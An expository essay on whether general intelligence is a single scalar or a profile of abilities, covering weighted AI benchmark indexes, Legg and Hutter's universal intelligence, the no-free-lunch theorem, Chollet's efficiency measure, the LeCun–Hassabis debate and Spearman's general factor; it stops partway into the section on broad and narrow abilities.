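# Whether general intelligence is a single dimension or a profile of many abilities

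## What it means to give intelligence a single score

One common definition of intelligence is the capacity to use information to reach goals. When people say that one student is more intelligent than another, or that this year's AI model is more intelligent than last year's, they treat intelligence as a quantity like height, with a single scale for people and machines alike. Psychologists have disagreed for more than a century about whether it is one, and the disagreement now affects how researchers test AI systems and forecast their progress. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, describe a spectrum between two views. Intelligence realists hold that intelligence is one universal capacity, which every intelligent system has to some degree. Intelligence pluralists hold that there are many capacities,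 each tied to the setting in which it developed, and that no common measure covers them all. Researchers seldom state which view they hold, but it shows in which tests they choose and how they interpret the results.

### Abilities, tasks and benchmarks

A task is a particular piece of work with some way of telling success from failure, such as translating a letter or repairing a program. An ability is whatever lets a system succeed at many tasks of one kind. Researchers can't observe an ability directly, so they infer it from results on tasks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks used to score AI models. Inferring an ability from a benchmark score can go wrong when the benchmark tests something other than what its designers had in mind. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026), a study in *Nature* found that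 current benchmarks often have this problem.

An ability profile lists a system's level on each of several abilities. A single score, or scalar, is meant to summarise them in one number. Raschka (2026), in *AA Intelligence Index*, reports a total of 26.0 for the language model Mistral Large 4, along with 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for a general category. A buyer who wants help with scientific programming would learn little from the total. The four category scores are averages of benchmark results, not direct measures of abilities. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes something closer to what psychologists mean by a profile, with a level on each of ten cognitive faculties, a comparison with a sample of people, and an estimate of the uncertainty in each level.

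Most of the AI systems in these comparisons are language models. A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, that takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. Developers first pre-train the network on an enormous body of text, using a program that compares the network's predictions with the words that actually follow and adjusts the numbers to make those words a little more probable. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers or carries out tasks. A person, another model or a checking program scores these attempts, and the training program adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

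Each of these stages is a selection regime, a process that determines which minds or models survive or grow stronger. The outcome depends on what the process tests, how often it tests, and the consequences of failure. Natural selection is another such regime, and The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Shape of Artificial Intelligence* attributes the different strengths of people and AI systems to the different regimes that produced them.

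### Two tasks and three systems

Suppose that three systems take the same two tests, one in coding and one in translation, with scores out of 100.

| System | Coding | Translation | Single score, weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Single score, weights 0.3 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 | 65 | 55 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| C | 50 | 35 | 42.5 | 39.5 |

A and B both beat C on each test, so C ranks last for anyone who cares about coding, translation or any mixture of the two. A and B are said to dominate C. One system dominates another when it does at least as well on every task and better on at least one.

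A and B win one test each, so ranking them requires deciding how much each test counts. The usual method is to take a weighted average of the results. Equal weights put A ahead, 65 to 60, but weights of 0.3 on coding and 0.7 on translation put B ahead, 60 to 55. If coding has weight *w* and translation has weight 1 − *w*, A's score is 40 + 50*w* and B's is always 60, so A leads only when *w* is above 0.4. Whether *w* should be above or below 0.4 depends on what somebody wants the systems for, which the test results don't show.

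A single score therefore always contains a choice of weights. Two systems rank the same way under any weights only if one is at least as good as the other at everything, and even then the size of the gap depends on the weights. A leads C by 22.5 points under equal weights and by 15.5 under the others, so we can say that A is more capable than C without choosing weights, but we have to choose them before saying that A is much more capable.

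The score also depends on the averaging formula. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) compares AI models under a family of averages that differ in an exponent, on the ground that an extreme deficiency in one area usually impairs a person's overall functioning. Lower exponents penalise low results more. In the example, with equal weights throughout, the ordinary average gives A 65 and B 60. The geometric mean, the square root of the product of the two results, gives both systems 60. The harmonic mean, which penalises low results even more, gives A about 55 and B 60.

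### Weights in published scores

Results for current AI models have the same structure. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports scores for three of them on FrontierSWE v2, a coding benchmark, and AutomationBench, a benchmark of business workflows. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% and 51.4%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 65.5% and 41.4%, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 61.2% and 53.9%. Fable 5.2 dominates GPT-6 Astra because it scored higher on both tests. It does not dominate Gemini 4 Carbon, but it still ranks higher under most weightings that anyone would propose. Gemini comes out ahead only if AutomationBench carries more than about 78% of the weight.

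As tests are added, it becomes rarer for one system to match or beat another on all of them, because a new test can break that dominance but cannot restore it. Tabletowo's *OpenAI odzyskuje prowadzenie. GPT-6.2 imponuje wynikami* compares Fable 5.2 with OpenAI's later GPT-6.2 Astra on six benchmarks. The OpenAI model leads on four and trails on the other two, by 1 point in making 3D parts from drawings and by 1.4 points in modifying code. Its largest lead in points is in legal analysis, 15% to 7.2%. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI describes this result as more than twice the pass rate, but in an average of percentages it counts as 7.8 points, so the choice of units partly determines how much each test affects the overall score, as weights do.

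The testing company Artificial Analysis combines nine benchmarks into its Intelligence Index. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives a quarter of the total each to knowledge work, coding, science and a general category. The company's version of AutomationBench counts for 5% of the total. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* reuses most of the same benchmarks in indexes for particular professions, where AutomationBench counts for 10% of the finance and accounting index and 35% of the strategy and operations index. The company sensibly bases the weights in these profession indexes on how often each capability appears in real tasks in the field, so they differ between fields.

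Leaving a test out of an index gives it a weight of zero, so changing the tests can change the ranking even if the models stay the same. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* followed two models through three versions of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index within a week. Claude Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra by 66 to 61 at the start. Four days later, Artificial Analysis added new tests and dropped one on which models had reached the ceiling, and the lead shrank to 57 to 55. Three days after that, it added AutomationBench and a new version of a coding test, and announced a tie at 53.

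Weighting all abilities equally is still a choice, because it assumes that points in one ability make up for the same number of points missing from another. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets out a score from 0% to 100% for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI with the breadth and depth of human cognitive skills, and gives each of ten domains 10%. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system with 90% on processing speed and 0% on long-term memory storage still gets 9 points for its speed, although it can retain nothing new from one session to the next.

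In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) conclude more generally that any formula for a precise level of general intelligence has rivals that are about as plausible and give very different levels, because there is no privileged way to list and weigh all possible goals and environments. This is convincing for systems like A and B, whose strengths lie in different areas, but less so where one system leads nearly everywhere. *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on superintelligence, agrees that intelligence is not a scalar but adds that humans far outclass chimpanzees. Both points can be accepted, because the comparison with chimpanzees requires a lead on most of the abilities in question, not a unit for measuring that lead.

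### Four claims that people run together

"Intelligence is one thing" can mean at least four things: systems can be ordered by ability, abilities correlate across a group, one mechanism causes them, or one number predicts what people care about. People often switch between these meanings. Oldenburg and colleagues define realism as a combination of three claims: a single process constitutes intelligence everywhere, science can discover that process, and systems rank by how closely they approximate it. A person can accept the ranking but doubt the process, or the reverse.

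A single score can rank particular systems. The ranking is justified if one system's results are higher on every ability, or if the order stays the same across a wide range of weights for those abilities. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated the levels of several AI systems on eight dimensions and found profiles of broadly the same shape at different heights. Semantic memory, language and social cognition were among the strongest dimensions, and action planning, instrumental reasoning and object permanence (understanding that things still exist when out of sight) were among the weakest. When two profiles are parallel, the higher one leads on every dimension, so the weights don't affect the ranking. This helps in comparing such models with each other, but much less in comparing a model with a person, because models reach expert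 level on many hard tasks and fail at others that most people find simple. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) calls this unevenness jaggedness.

**Correlation.** Two abilities correlate positively when the members of a group who are better at one tend to be better at the other. Correlation describes the group, based on results from many people, animals or models. The example above shows that it differs from ordering. Across A, B and C, the correlation between coding and translation is about −0.1, although A and B both dominate C. Adding a fourth system that scores 10 on each test raises the correlation to about 0.7, but A, B and C are unchanged, and the ranking of A and B still depends on the weights. In people, scores on mental tests do correlate positively, and psychologists summarise the pattern with a statistical dimension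 called the general factor.

The choice of weights matters less when abilities are strongly correlated. If members of a group who are high on one ability are usually high on the rest, most weightings will rank the group similarly, though particular pairs may still swap places. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept this, since they argue that a single scale loses a great deal of information to the extent that the correlations are weak.

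Correlations between test scores could come from a single capacity that every test uses, or from many small processes, if each test uses some of them and different tests share some. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to intervene or examine a system's internal workings. They can train a system on one task and see which others improve, or disable one component and see whether performance falls on every task or only on some.

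A broad average can be computed without assuming that an underlying trait produces the performance. For this reason, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, separate generality from realism. They define a model's generality as its expected performance on a task drawn at random from some distribution of tasks. Realism adds the claim that this performance derives from an underlying trait. They recommend that evaluators keep generality and drop the trait. Their definition still has the problem of A and B, because a distribution that draws coding tasks 30% of the time gives coding a weight of 0.3. They also point out that two models with the same average may fail in different places, one only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest, so evaluators cannot predict from the average alone how performance will change when the mix of difficulties changes.

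A single score may be useful whatever its causes, provided it predicts results that weren't used to calculate it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives each model one capability number *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. A model's expected score on a benchmark is an S-shaped function of *α*(*C* − *D*), and it equals 50% when capability matches difficulty. The researchers fitted these numbers to 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The fitting procedure therefore determines how much weight each benchmark gets, though people still choose the benchmarks. The researchers say that a single number cannot fully capture a model's capabilities, and that they assumed one for simplicity.

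They then used *C* to predict each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes people. They fitted the relation on about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest. *C* accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. Both *C* and the time horizon rose over the years the data cover, which may explain part of the fit, but *C* was still a better predictor than a typical benchmark. Its errors followed a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and several did worse than predicted on one that involves images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on images.

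A single score can predict poorly if it comes from a badly chosen test. Dhar and colleagues compared models' results on the ARC-AGI puzzles, which many researchers treat as a test of general intelligence, with their rankings on LMArena, which records people's preferences between models' answers. They found that models that ranked higher on one did not reliably rank higher on the other. This is evidence against using one kind of puzzle to measure overall ability, but it does little to weaken the case for averaging scores across many kinds of tests.

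Profiles can also predict performance. The *Nature* study that Cambridge Judge Business School describes rates each task on how much it demands of 18 dimensions, including attention and reasoning, and derives a model's profile from its successes and failures on those tasks. Comparing this profile with the demands of a new task predicts whether the model will succeed at it. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* falls between a single score and an 18-dimension profile. It gives each test-taker four skill levels, partly because some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for models, so no single order of difficulty fits both. The success of the 18-dimension method does not refute the capability number of Ho and colleagues, because they set out to predict a broad summary of what a model can do, not whether it will succeed at one particular task.

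## Intelligence defined as success across all possible tasks

An index built from nine benchmarks depends on which nine someone chose. One way to avoid that choice is to count every task a computer could present and weight them by a mathematical rule. The best-known attempt is *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007). It condenses definitions collected from psychologists and AI researchers into the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, then turns this phrase into a formula that applies equally to a person, a fly or a program.

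### Universal intelligence

In each round of Legg and Hutter's framework, an environment gives an agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent then picks an action. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins and rewards the agent for correctly guessing the number of heads. An agent that always guesses one head is right half the time. The rewards define the goal, so nobody has to explain the task to the agent, just as a trainer guides an animal with food instead of instructions.

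Legg and Hutter include every environment that a computer program can simulate, with or without chance events, provided that its rewards never add up to more than 1. An agent's universal intelligence is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all these environments.

- π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each next action after any history of observations, rewards and actions.
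- μ is one environment.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, when that program runs on a fixed computer called the reference machine. Mathematicians call this length Kolmogorov complexity. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, while a long record of coin tosses almost always has high complexity because no short program reproduces it.
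- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of program length halves it.

The weights favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Legg and Hutter point out that intelligence tests already rely on it. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 is supposed to answer 10, although a more complicated polynomial fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. An agent that expects simple patterns should therefore do well on average. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. Weighting by simplicity also ignores how much success in each environment matters to anyone, and simple environments are not more important even if they are more likely.

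The result is a single number by construction. Each V lies between 0 and 1, and Legg and Hutter use a kind of reference machine on which the weights add up to at most 1, so the infinite sum also lies between 0 and 1. This would be true even if success in one environment were unrelated to success in any other, so the fact that the formula reduces an infinitely long ability profile to a single number is not evidence that the abilities are correlated.

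The measure orders some simple agents sensibly. Legg and Hutter describe a learner that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation, follows the table 90% of the time and acts at random otherwise. It beats a purely random agent in almost every environment. A version that remembers two rounds instead of one can also succeed where the reward comes from alternating between two actions. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, ranks below even the basic learner. It would earn a high reward at chess, but chess counts for little in the measure, and Deep Blue could do nothing else. Legg and Hutter were unsure where people would rank. Much of the brain is specialised for processing information from human senses, so they thought some learning algorithms might not rank far below people.

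Nobody can calculate these scores exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe the measure as only asymptotically computable, meaning a program can get ever closer to the true value without establishing how close it is. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) raises another problem, which is that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, about the length of twelve typed characters, determine almost the whole score. Most tasks people care about probably need longer descriptions, so they would add almost nothing to the score directly. An agent that learns quickly in simple environments may also do well in complicated ones, but researchers would have to test that correlation between abilities separately.

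### How the reference machine changes the ranking

The length of a program depends on the programming language. A language with a built-in command for an operation can express it in a few bits, while another language may need many. K therefore depends on the reference machine, and so do the weights.

Suppose only two environments count. Repeat gives an agent a total reward of 1 if it always takes the same action, and Alternate does so if it always switches actions. One agent always repeats and another always switches, so each earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. On machine U, Repeat has complexity 3 and Alternate has complexity 5. Machine U′ swaps these values.

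| Reference machine | Weight of Repeat | Weight of Alternate | Score of the repeating agent | Score of the switching agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 1/8 | 1/32 | 0.125 | 0.031 |
| U′ | 1/32 | 1/8 | 0.031 | 0.125 |

Neither agent has changed, but the one that scored four times as much as the other now scores a quarter as much. A theorem limits how much K can change. Any universal machine can imitate any other by first running a translation program, so switching machines adds at most the length of that program to K. This is a small change when K is in the millions. But the formula puts K in an exponent, so a shift of 2 bits changes a weight by a factor of 4, and a shift of 20 bits by a factor of about a million.

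Legg and Hutter knew that changing the machine could change the ranking, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed that the effect could be large. In one example, they construct an environment where one first action brings the maximum reward forever and the other brings none. They give this environment 99.9% of the weight and spread the remaining 0.1% over all environments in the usual way. The measure still qualifies as universal because every environment has some weight. Yet an agent's first action determines whether it scores above 0.999 or below 0.001, whatever else the agent can do.

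The same method can give even the theoretically best agent a low score. Hutter had earlier defined AIXI, an agent that always chooses the action with the highest expected reward under the universal weights, though no computer could run it. AIXI gets the top score on its own reference machine, but Leike and Hutter proved that under other weights it can score arbitrarily close to zero while the best possible score stays near 1. They also proved that for any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, some choice of weights gives it nearly the top score, and they concluded that the score is entirely subjective.

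Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, but they found no satisfactory definition of a natural one. Without a definition, it is hard to make precise the objection that nobody would choose such contrived machines. Leike and Hutter describe Markus Müller's attempt to average over all machines according to how easily each imitates the others, which failed because the average he needed does not exist. Another proposal is to allow only machines that need a short translation program to and from some standard machine, but this leaves open which machine is the standard. It may not exclude the contrived machines either, since one of them can run the standard machine's programs with about 10 extra bits.

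The previous section described cases in which one system dominates another, so that the ranking needs no weights. Leike and Hutter's paper also shows that no agent dominates any other across all computable environments, a result that matters more for the question of a single scale. For any two agents that behave differently, there is an environment that gives one of them full reward forever and the other nothing once their actions first differ. Every comparison between agents therefore depends on weights. Under any sensible reference machine, an agent that learns will probably score higher than one that acts at random, but the ranking of two capable agents with different strengths may depend on which machine is used.

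### The no-free-lunch theorem

In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved that if all problems get equal weight, rather than simple ones getting more, all search methods do equally well on average. Their theorem assumes a finite set of candidate solutions and a finite set of possible values. A problem is any assignment of one value to each candidate. A search method tries candidates one at a time, never repeating one, and may use the values it has seen to choose the next. For any two search methods and any number of tries, each possible sequence of observed values comes up in exactly as many problems with one method as with the other. Any measure of success that depends only on the observed values therefore has the same average over all problems for both methods.

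For example, if three boxes in a row can each hold a prize or be empty, there are eight possible arrangements. One method is to open the boxes from left to right. Another is to open the middle box first, then the right-hand box if the middle one held a prize and the left-hand box if it didn't. After two openings, each method yields two prizes in two of the eight arrangements, one prize in four and none in two. The second method does no better overall, although it seems cleverer because the first result determines which box to open next.

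If the prizes always fill exactly two neighbouring boxes, only two arrangements remain. Starting in the middle finds a prize at once in both of them, while starting on the left does so in only one. The other six arrangements cancel this advantage, because starting in the middle finds a prize at once in two of them and starting on the left does so in three.

The theorem depends on equal weighting. When all eight arrangements are equally likely, finding a prize in one box provides no information about the others. The same holds for larger problems. Almost all the problems in an equally weighted average have no pattern for a method to exploit. Legg and Hutter reject the objection that the theorem makes universal intelligence impossible, because their weights are unequal. The weights could not be equal, since equal positive weights on infinitely many environments would add up to infinity.

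The theorem limits what a single score can measure. If all problems are weighted equally, every search method gets the same score, so ranking the methods requires unequal weights, and the ranking then depends on the weights chosen. A learner does better than chance only if its built-in assumptions suit the problems it meets, and no assumptions suit every problem. A learner could still have very broad abilities in a world where most problems share some structure.

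### Chollet's alternative

François Chollet, an AI researcher, accepts this limit and drops the idea of an absolute scale. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over a stated scope of tasks. Chollet objects to measuring performance alone because developers can raise it by adding training data. OpenAI trained a program on 45,000 years of play at the video game Dota 2, and it beat top human players. Within days of the program's public release, players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably. With unlimited examples, even a large table that matches each new situation to the most similar stored one would master any video game, but it would be no better prepared for a new kind of task.

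In outline, each task contributes the following amount to a system's intelligence:

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience).

Generalisation difficulty is the share of a good solution that is missing from the simplest program that fits the training. Priors are the share of the solution built into the system before training. Experience is the relevant new information the system receives while learning. Suppose two learners reach a skill of 1 on a task with difficulty 0.6, and both start with priors of 0.2. The first needs experience of 0.4, so its score is 0.6 ÷ (0.2 + 0.4) = 1. The second needs experience of 1, so its score is 0.6 ÷ (0.2 + 1) = 0.5. By this definition, the first is twice as intelligent on that task, although both are equally skilled.

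Legg and Hutter would disagree about the table of stored situations. If an absurdly large table succeeds in a wide range of environments, they count it as intelligent, because they care only about what an agent achieves. They add that if a rat could solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it more intelligent than the human for having a smaller brain. Their formula also favours agents that learn quickly, because slow learners miss rewards along the way, and this narrows the difference. But unlike Chollet's, their formula makes no deduction for knowledge that a designer put in beforehand.

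Chollet's measure is still one number for any scope of tasks. It multiplies each task's contribution by a value that Chollet calls subjective, then averages the results across the scope. Chollet recommends using the range of tasks that people can do as the scope, because it is the only one we know how to assess.

The tests that grew out of this work simplify further. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a system explores unfamiliar game-like environments. The paper lists data, time, computing power and risk as separate resources, then replaces them all with the number of moves needed to solve an environment on first contact. A system beats the benchmark when it needs no more moves than people do, averaged over all the hidden environments. Measuring efficiency reveals differences that accuracy misses, since *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems with similar accuracy differed in efficiency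 by a factor of more than a thousand. But *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a test restricted to one class of abstract puzzle measures aptitude for those puzzles, not general intelligence.

### LeCun and Hassabis on human generality

If even human intelligence is limited in scope, "general" may not be the right word for it. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reported a public argument over this in December 2025. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence.

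LeCun says people use "general intelligence" to mean human-level intelligence, and so assume that human intelligence is general. He thinks this is an illusion. In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he describes human intelligence as a specialised set of abilities that evolution found useful for survival. His favourite evidence is that a $30 gadget can beat people at chess. He also cites the no-free-lunch theorems, which he takes to show that any learning system can learn only a small number of tasks efficiently.

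Hassabis concedes that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from, but by generality he means that the system's architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He considers human brains and today's large AI models to be approximate Turing machines, which are idealised computers with unlimited memory. A universal Turing machine can run any program.

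LeCun and three co-authors answered in February 2026 with *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They deny confusing the two terms, because they think humans have neither kind of intelligence. Even if the brain is approximately a Turing machine, they argue, its memory, time and attention are finite, so people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. In their view, people feel that their intelligence is general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots.

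Humans can represent only a sliver of all possible rules, but the same is true of every machine that anyone will ever build. For example, a rule might give a yes or no answer for every combination of 100 yes-or-no facts. There are about 10^30 combinations. If the answers follow no pattern, the only way to store the rule is to list them all, and no brain or computer could hold the list. Nearly all possible rules are of this kind. Like the no-free-lunch theorem, this argument gives patternless problems the same weight as useful ones. It rules out a system that can do everything, which Hassabis did not claim to have found, but it doesn't measure how broad human ability is among problems that have some structure.

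LeCun attributes human weakness at chess to a lack of memory and speed for searching through possible moves. Goldfeder and colleagues go further and argue that Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest player in history, is good at chess only by human standards. This shows that the best human performance is a poor guide to what is possible, and that humans are weak at a task where people once thought they were strong. It doesn't show that human abilities are narrow, because a general ability need not be the best at each task. The $30 gadget beats people at chess but at almost nothing else. Legg and Hutter used chess to make the opposite point. If somebody changed the rules, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

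Chollet has better evidence for human specialisation. People quickly find close to the shortest route through a small number of points on a map. When asked for the longest route instead, they do worse than a computer following one of the simplest possible rules, going to the farthest remaining point each time. People seem to solve the first task by eye, using abilities that evolved for finding their way around, and these don't help when the goal is reversed. A shortage of memory is a harder way to explain such a gap, because the two tasks are so closely related.

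**The invention of chess.** Hassabis replied to the chess example that it is amazing that people invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. This is good evidence against a narrow reading of LeCun's claim, taken to mean that people can do only what their ancestors needed to do. Chollet makes the same observation about human bodies, which can play basketball and climb Everest although they evolved for neither. But Hassabis's examples have two weaknesses as evidence of generality. People invented chess for people to play, so it was bound to be within human reach, and there is no list of the inventions that nobody thought of. An airliner is also the work of thousands of people using mathematics, writing and machines from earlier generations, so it shows what human societies can do with tools, which is more than any one brain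 can do.

### What can be learned in principle

Hassabis's strongest premise is that a brain with enough time and memory could learn anything computable. Webull reported that LeCun called the dispute largely semantic. He conceded that the brain is Turing complete in theory, meaning it could run any program with unlimited resources, but said it is very inefficient at most computational problems.

The chess example also shows how much this concession matters. Suppose a chess program needs ten billion elementary steps to choose a move. A person with a copy of the program, a pencil and enough paper could carry out the same steps and arrive at the same move, but at one step per second this would take more than 300 years. The person could play as well as the program in principle, but would not live long enough to choose a single move.

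The ability to run any program with unlimited resources is also a property that a system either has or lacks. A cheap laptop and a supercomputer both have it, if we imagine adding memory without limit, so we cannot use it to rank systems that have it. It is compatible with any ability profile, since it puts no limit on how long each task takes. It also doesn't guarantee learning. A laptop with no software could run any program but will learn nothing, because running a supplied program is a different task from finding the right program from examples. The no-free-lunch theorem implies that a system needs assumptions about which programs are likely in order to learn from examples.

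The premise does support a more modest conclusion. If a system can in principle carry out any computation, its weak points are tasks it does inefficiently rather than tasks it can never do, so more time, better tools or further training might remove them. Only evidence about a particular weakness can show how much they would help with it.

LeCun and Hassabis agree on most of the facts, apart from their claims about what is possible in principle. Both accept that finite systems specialise and that people can learn a remarkable range of things. They disagree about which tasks should count in calling a mind general. Goldfeder and colleagues regard Chollet's phrase "general in a limited sense" as a contradiction, but it fits ordinary usage, since a general hospital treats many conditions but not all.

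### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to aim for what they call superhuman adaptable intelligence instead of generality. A system has this intelligence if it can adapt to outperform humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans cannot do. They propose to measure it by how quickly a system acquires new skills. They acknowledge that this is close to Chollet's definition, but they reject human performance as the standard because, they argue, it would restrict tests to human tasks and human limits.

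They base their case for specialisation on finite resources. A system that devotes all its capacity to one task should usually beat one that must also cover unrelated tasks. They give AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, as an example, and expect the best AI for folding proteins to be a different system from the best AI for folding laundry. The argument is convincing for tasks with little in common, but weaker where learning one task helps with another. They acknowledge that training on several tasks can improve performance when the tasks share an underlying structure.

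They also dismiss Legg and Hutter's definition as infeasible, because no finite system could be strong in all computable environments. This objection fails because universal intelligence is a measure, and a measure can be useful even if nothing reaches its maximum. The measure's dependence on the reference machine is a much more serious problem.

Measuring intelligence by speed of adaptation also requires weighting the tasks, because a system may learn quickly to predict protein structures but slowly to do laundry. Goldfeder and colleagues include only tasks that have utility, but they leave others to define utility, suggesting economic value or agreement within a society.

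## The general factor in human test scores

Legg and Hutter chose a rule for weighting tasks before testing anyone. Psychologists usually give many different tests to the same people and calculate the weights from the correlations between the scores.

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman, in *General Intelligence*, compared children's school results with their ability to tell apart similar sounds, shades and weights. His most reliable results came from a boys' preparatory school, where he played pairs of notes to 33 pupils and had them write down which was higher. He compared their accuracy with their examination ranks in four subjects, adjusted for age, and with their rank in music. Boys who took music lessons could hear much smaller differences in pitch, so he limited the pitch comparison to the 22 who took them. In the table of his results, a correlation of 1 means that two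 rankings agree perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

All fifteen correlations are positive, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. Hundreds of studies have found it since, and *Process Overlap Theory* (Kovacs and Conway, 2016) describes it as perhaps the most replicated result in psychology.

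Spearman also noticed that the correlations shrink fairly steadily towards the bottom right of the table. He explained this by supposing that every subject depends on one common function, some more than others. A subject's loading is its correlation with that function. If nothing else links two subjects, their correlation equals the product of their loadings, so the correlations for classics should be a constant multiple of those for English. The multiple is between 1.22 and 1.24 for correlations with French, pitch and music, but 1.09 for mathematics, so the fit is good but imperfect.

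Spearman concluded that dissimilar intellectual activities correlate because they all depend on "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". The words in brackets considerably weaken the case for a single ability, since a group of functions need not work as one. He also found that closely related activities share something extra. For example, two Latin exercises had something in common that two French exercises lacked, and vice versa.

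### How a general factor is calculated

The general factor, or g, is the single statistical dimension that best accounts for the correlations among many tests. The simplest approximation is the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variance, or spread of people's scores around the average.

Researchers first rescale each test so that its variance is 1, which makes the total variance of *k* tests equal to *k*. They then look for the weights that maximize the variance of the weighted sum of the scores. They require the squares of the weights to add up to 1, because otherwise bigger weights alone could increase the variance.

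If every pair of tests correlates at *r*, the variance of the weighted sum is

1 − *r* + *r* × (sum of the weights)².

When *r* is positive, this is largest when the sum of the weights is largest, which happens when all the weights are equal. Each weight is then 1/√*k*, their sum is √*k*, and the variance is 1 + (*k* − 1)*r*. Dividing by the total variance gives the share that the first principal component holds:

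(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) ÷ *k*.

If ten tests all correlate at 0.3, the general factor accounts for 3.7 ÷ 10, or 37%, of the variance in scores. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) gives a similar figure for people, about 40%. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) gives a range of 40% to 60%. A general factor of the usual size therefore needs only modest correlations between tests.

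The first principal component's share of the variance also depends on the number of tests. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.3, the share is 65% for two tests and about 31% for a hundred. Ten completely unrelated tests still give 10%, because each component holds a tenth of the variance and one of them has to be counted as the first. Spearman's six measures have an average correlation of 0.61, and their first component holds at least 68% of the variance. It would be misleading to compare this directly with the 40% from larger and more varied sets of tests. The same formula applies to animals and language models.

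Factor analysis, the method psychologists more often use, separates what the tests share from what is specific to each, including measurement error. In the example with ten tests, a single factor with a loading of about 0.55 on each test reproduces every correlation, because 0.55 × 0.55 is about 0.3. This factor accounts for 30% of the variance. The first principal component accounts for 7 percentage points more because it also includes some of what is specific to each test.

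Finding a general factor adds no evidence beyond the correlations between test scores. Kovacs and Conway point out that when all the correlations in a table are positive, factor analysis can always extract a factor that correlates positively with every test. This is mathematically necessary, so a theory of intelligence has to explain why the correlations are positive.

### Broad and narrow abilities

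Spearman's single factor leaves some correlations between test scores unexplained. For example, vocabulary correlates more strongly with reading comprehension than with mental rotation, the ability to imagine an object turned around. In 1938 the American psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed replacing the general factor with several primary mental abilities, each responsible for performance on one group of tests.

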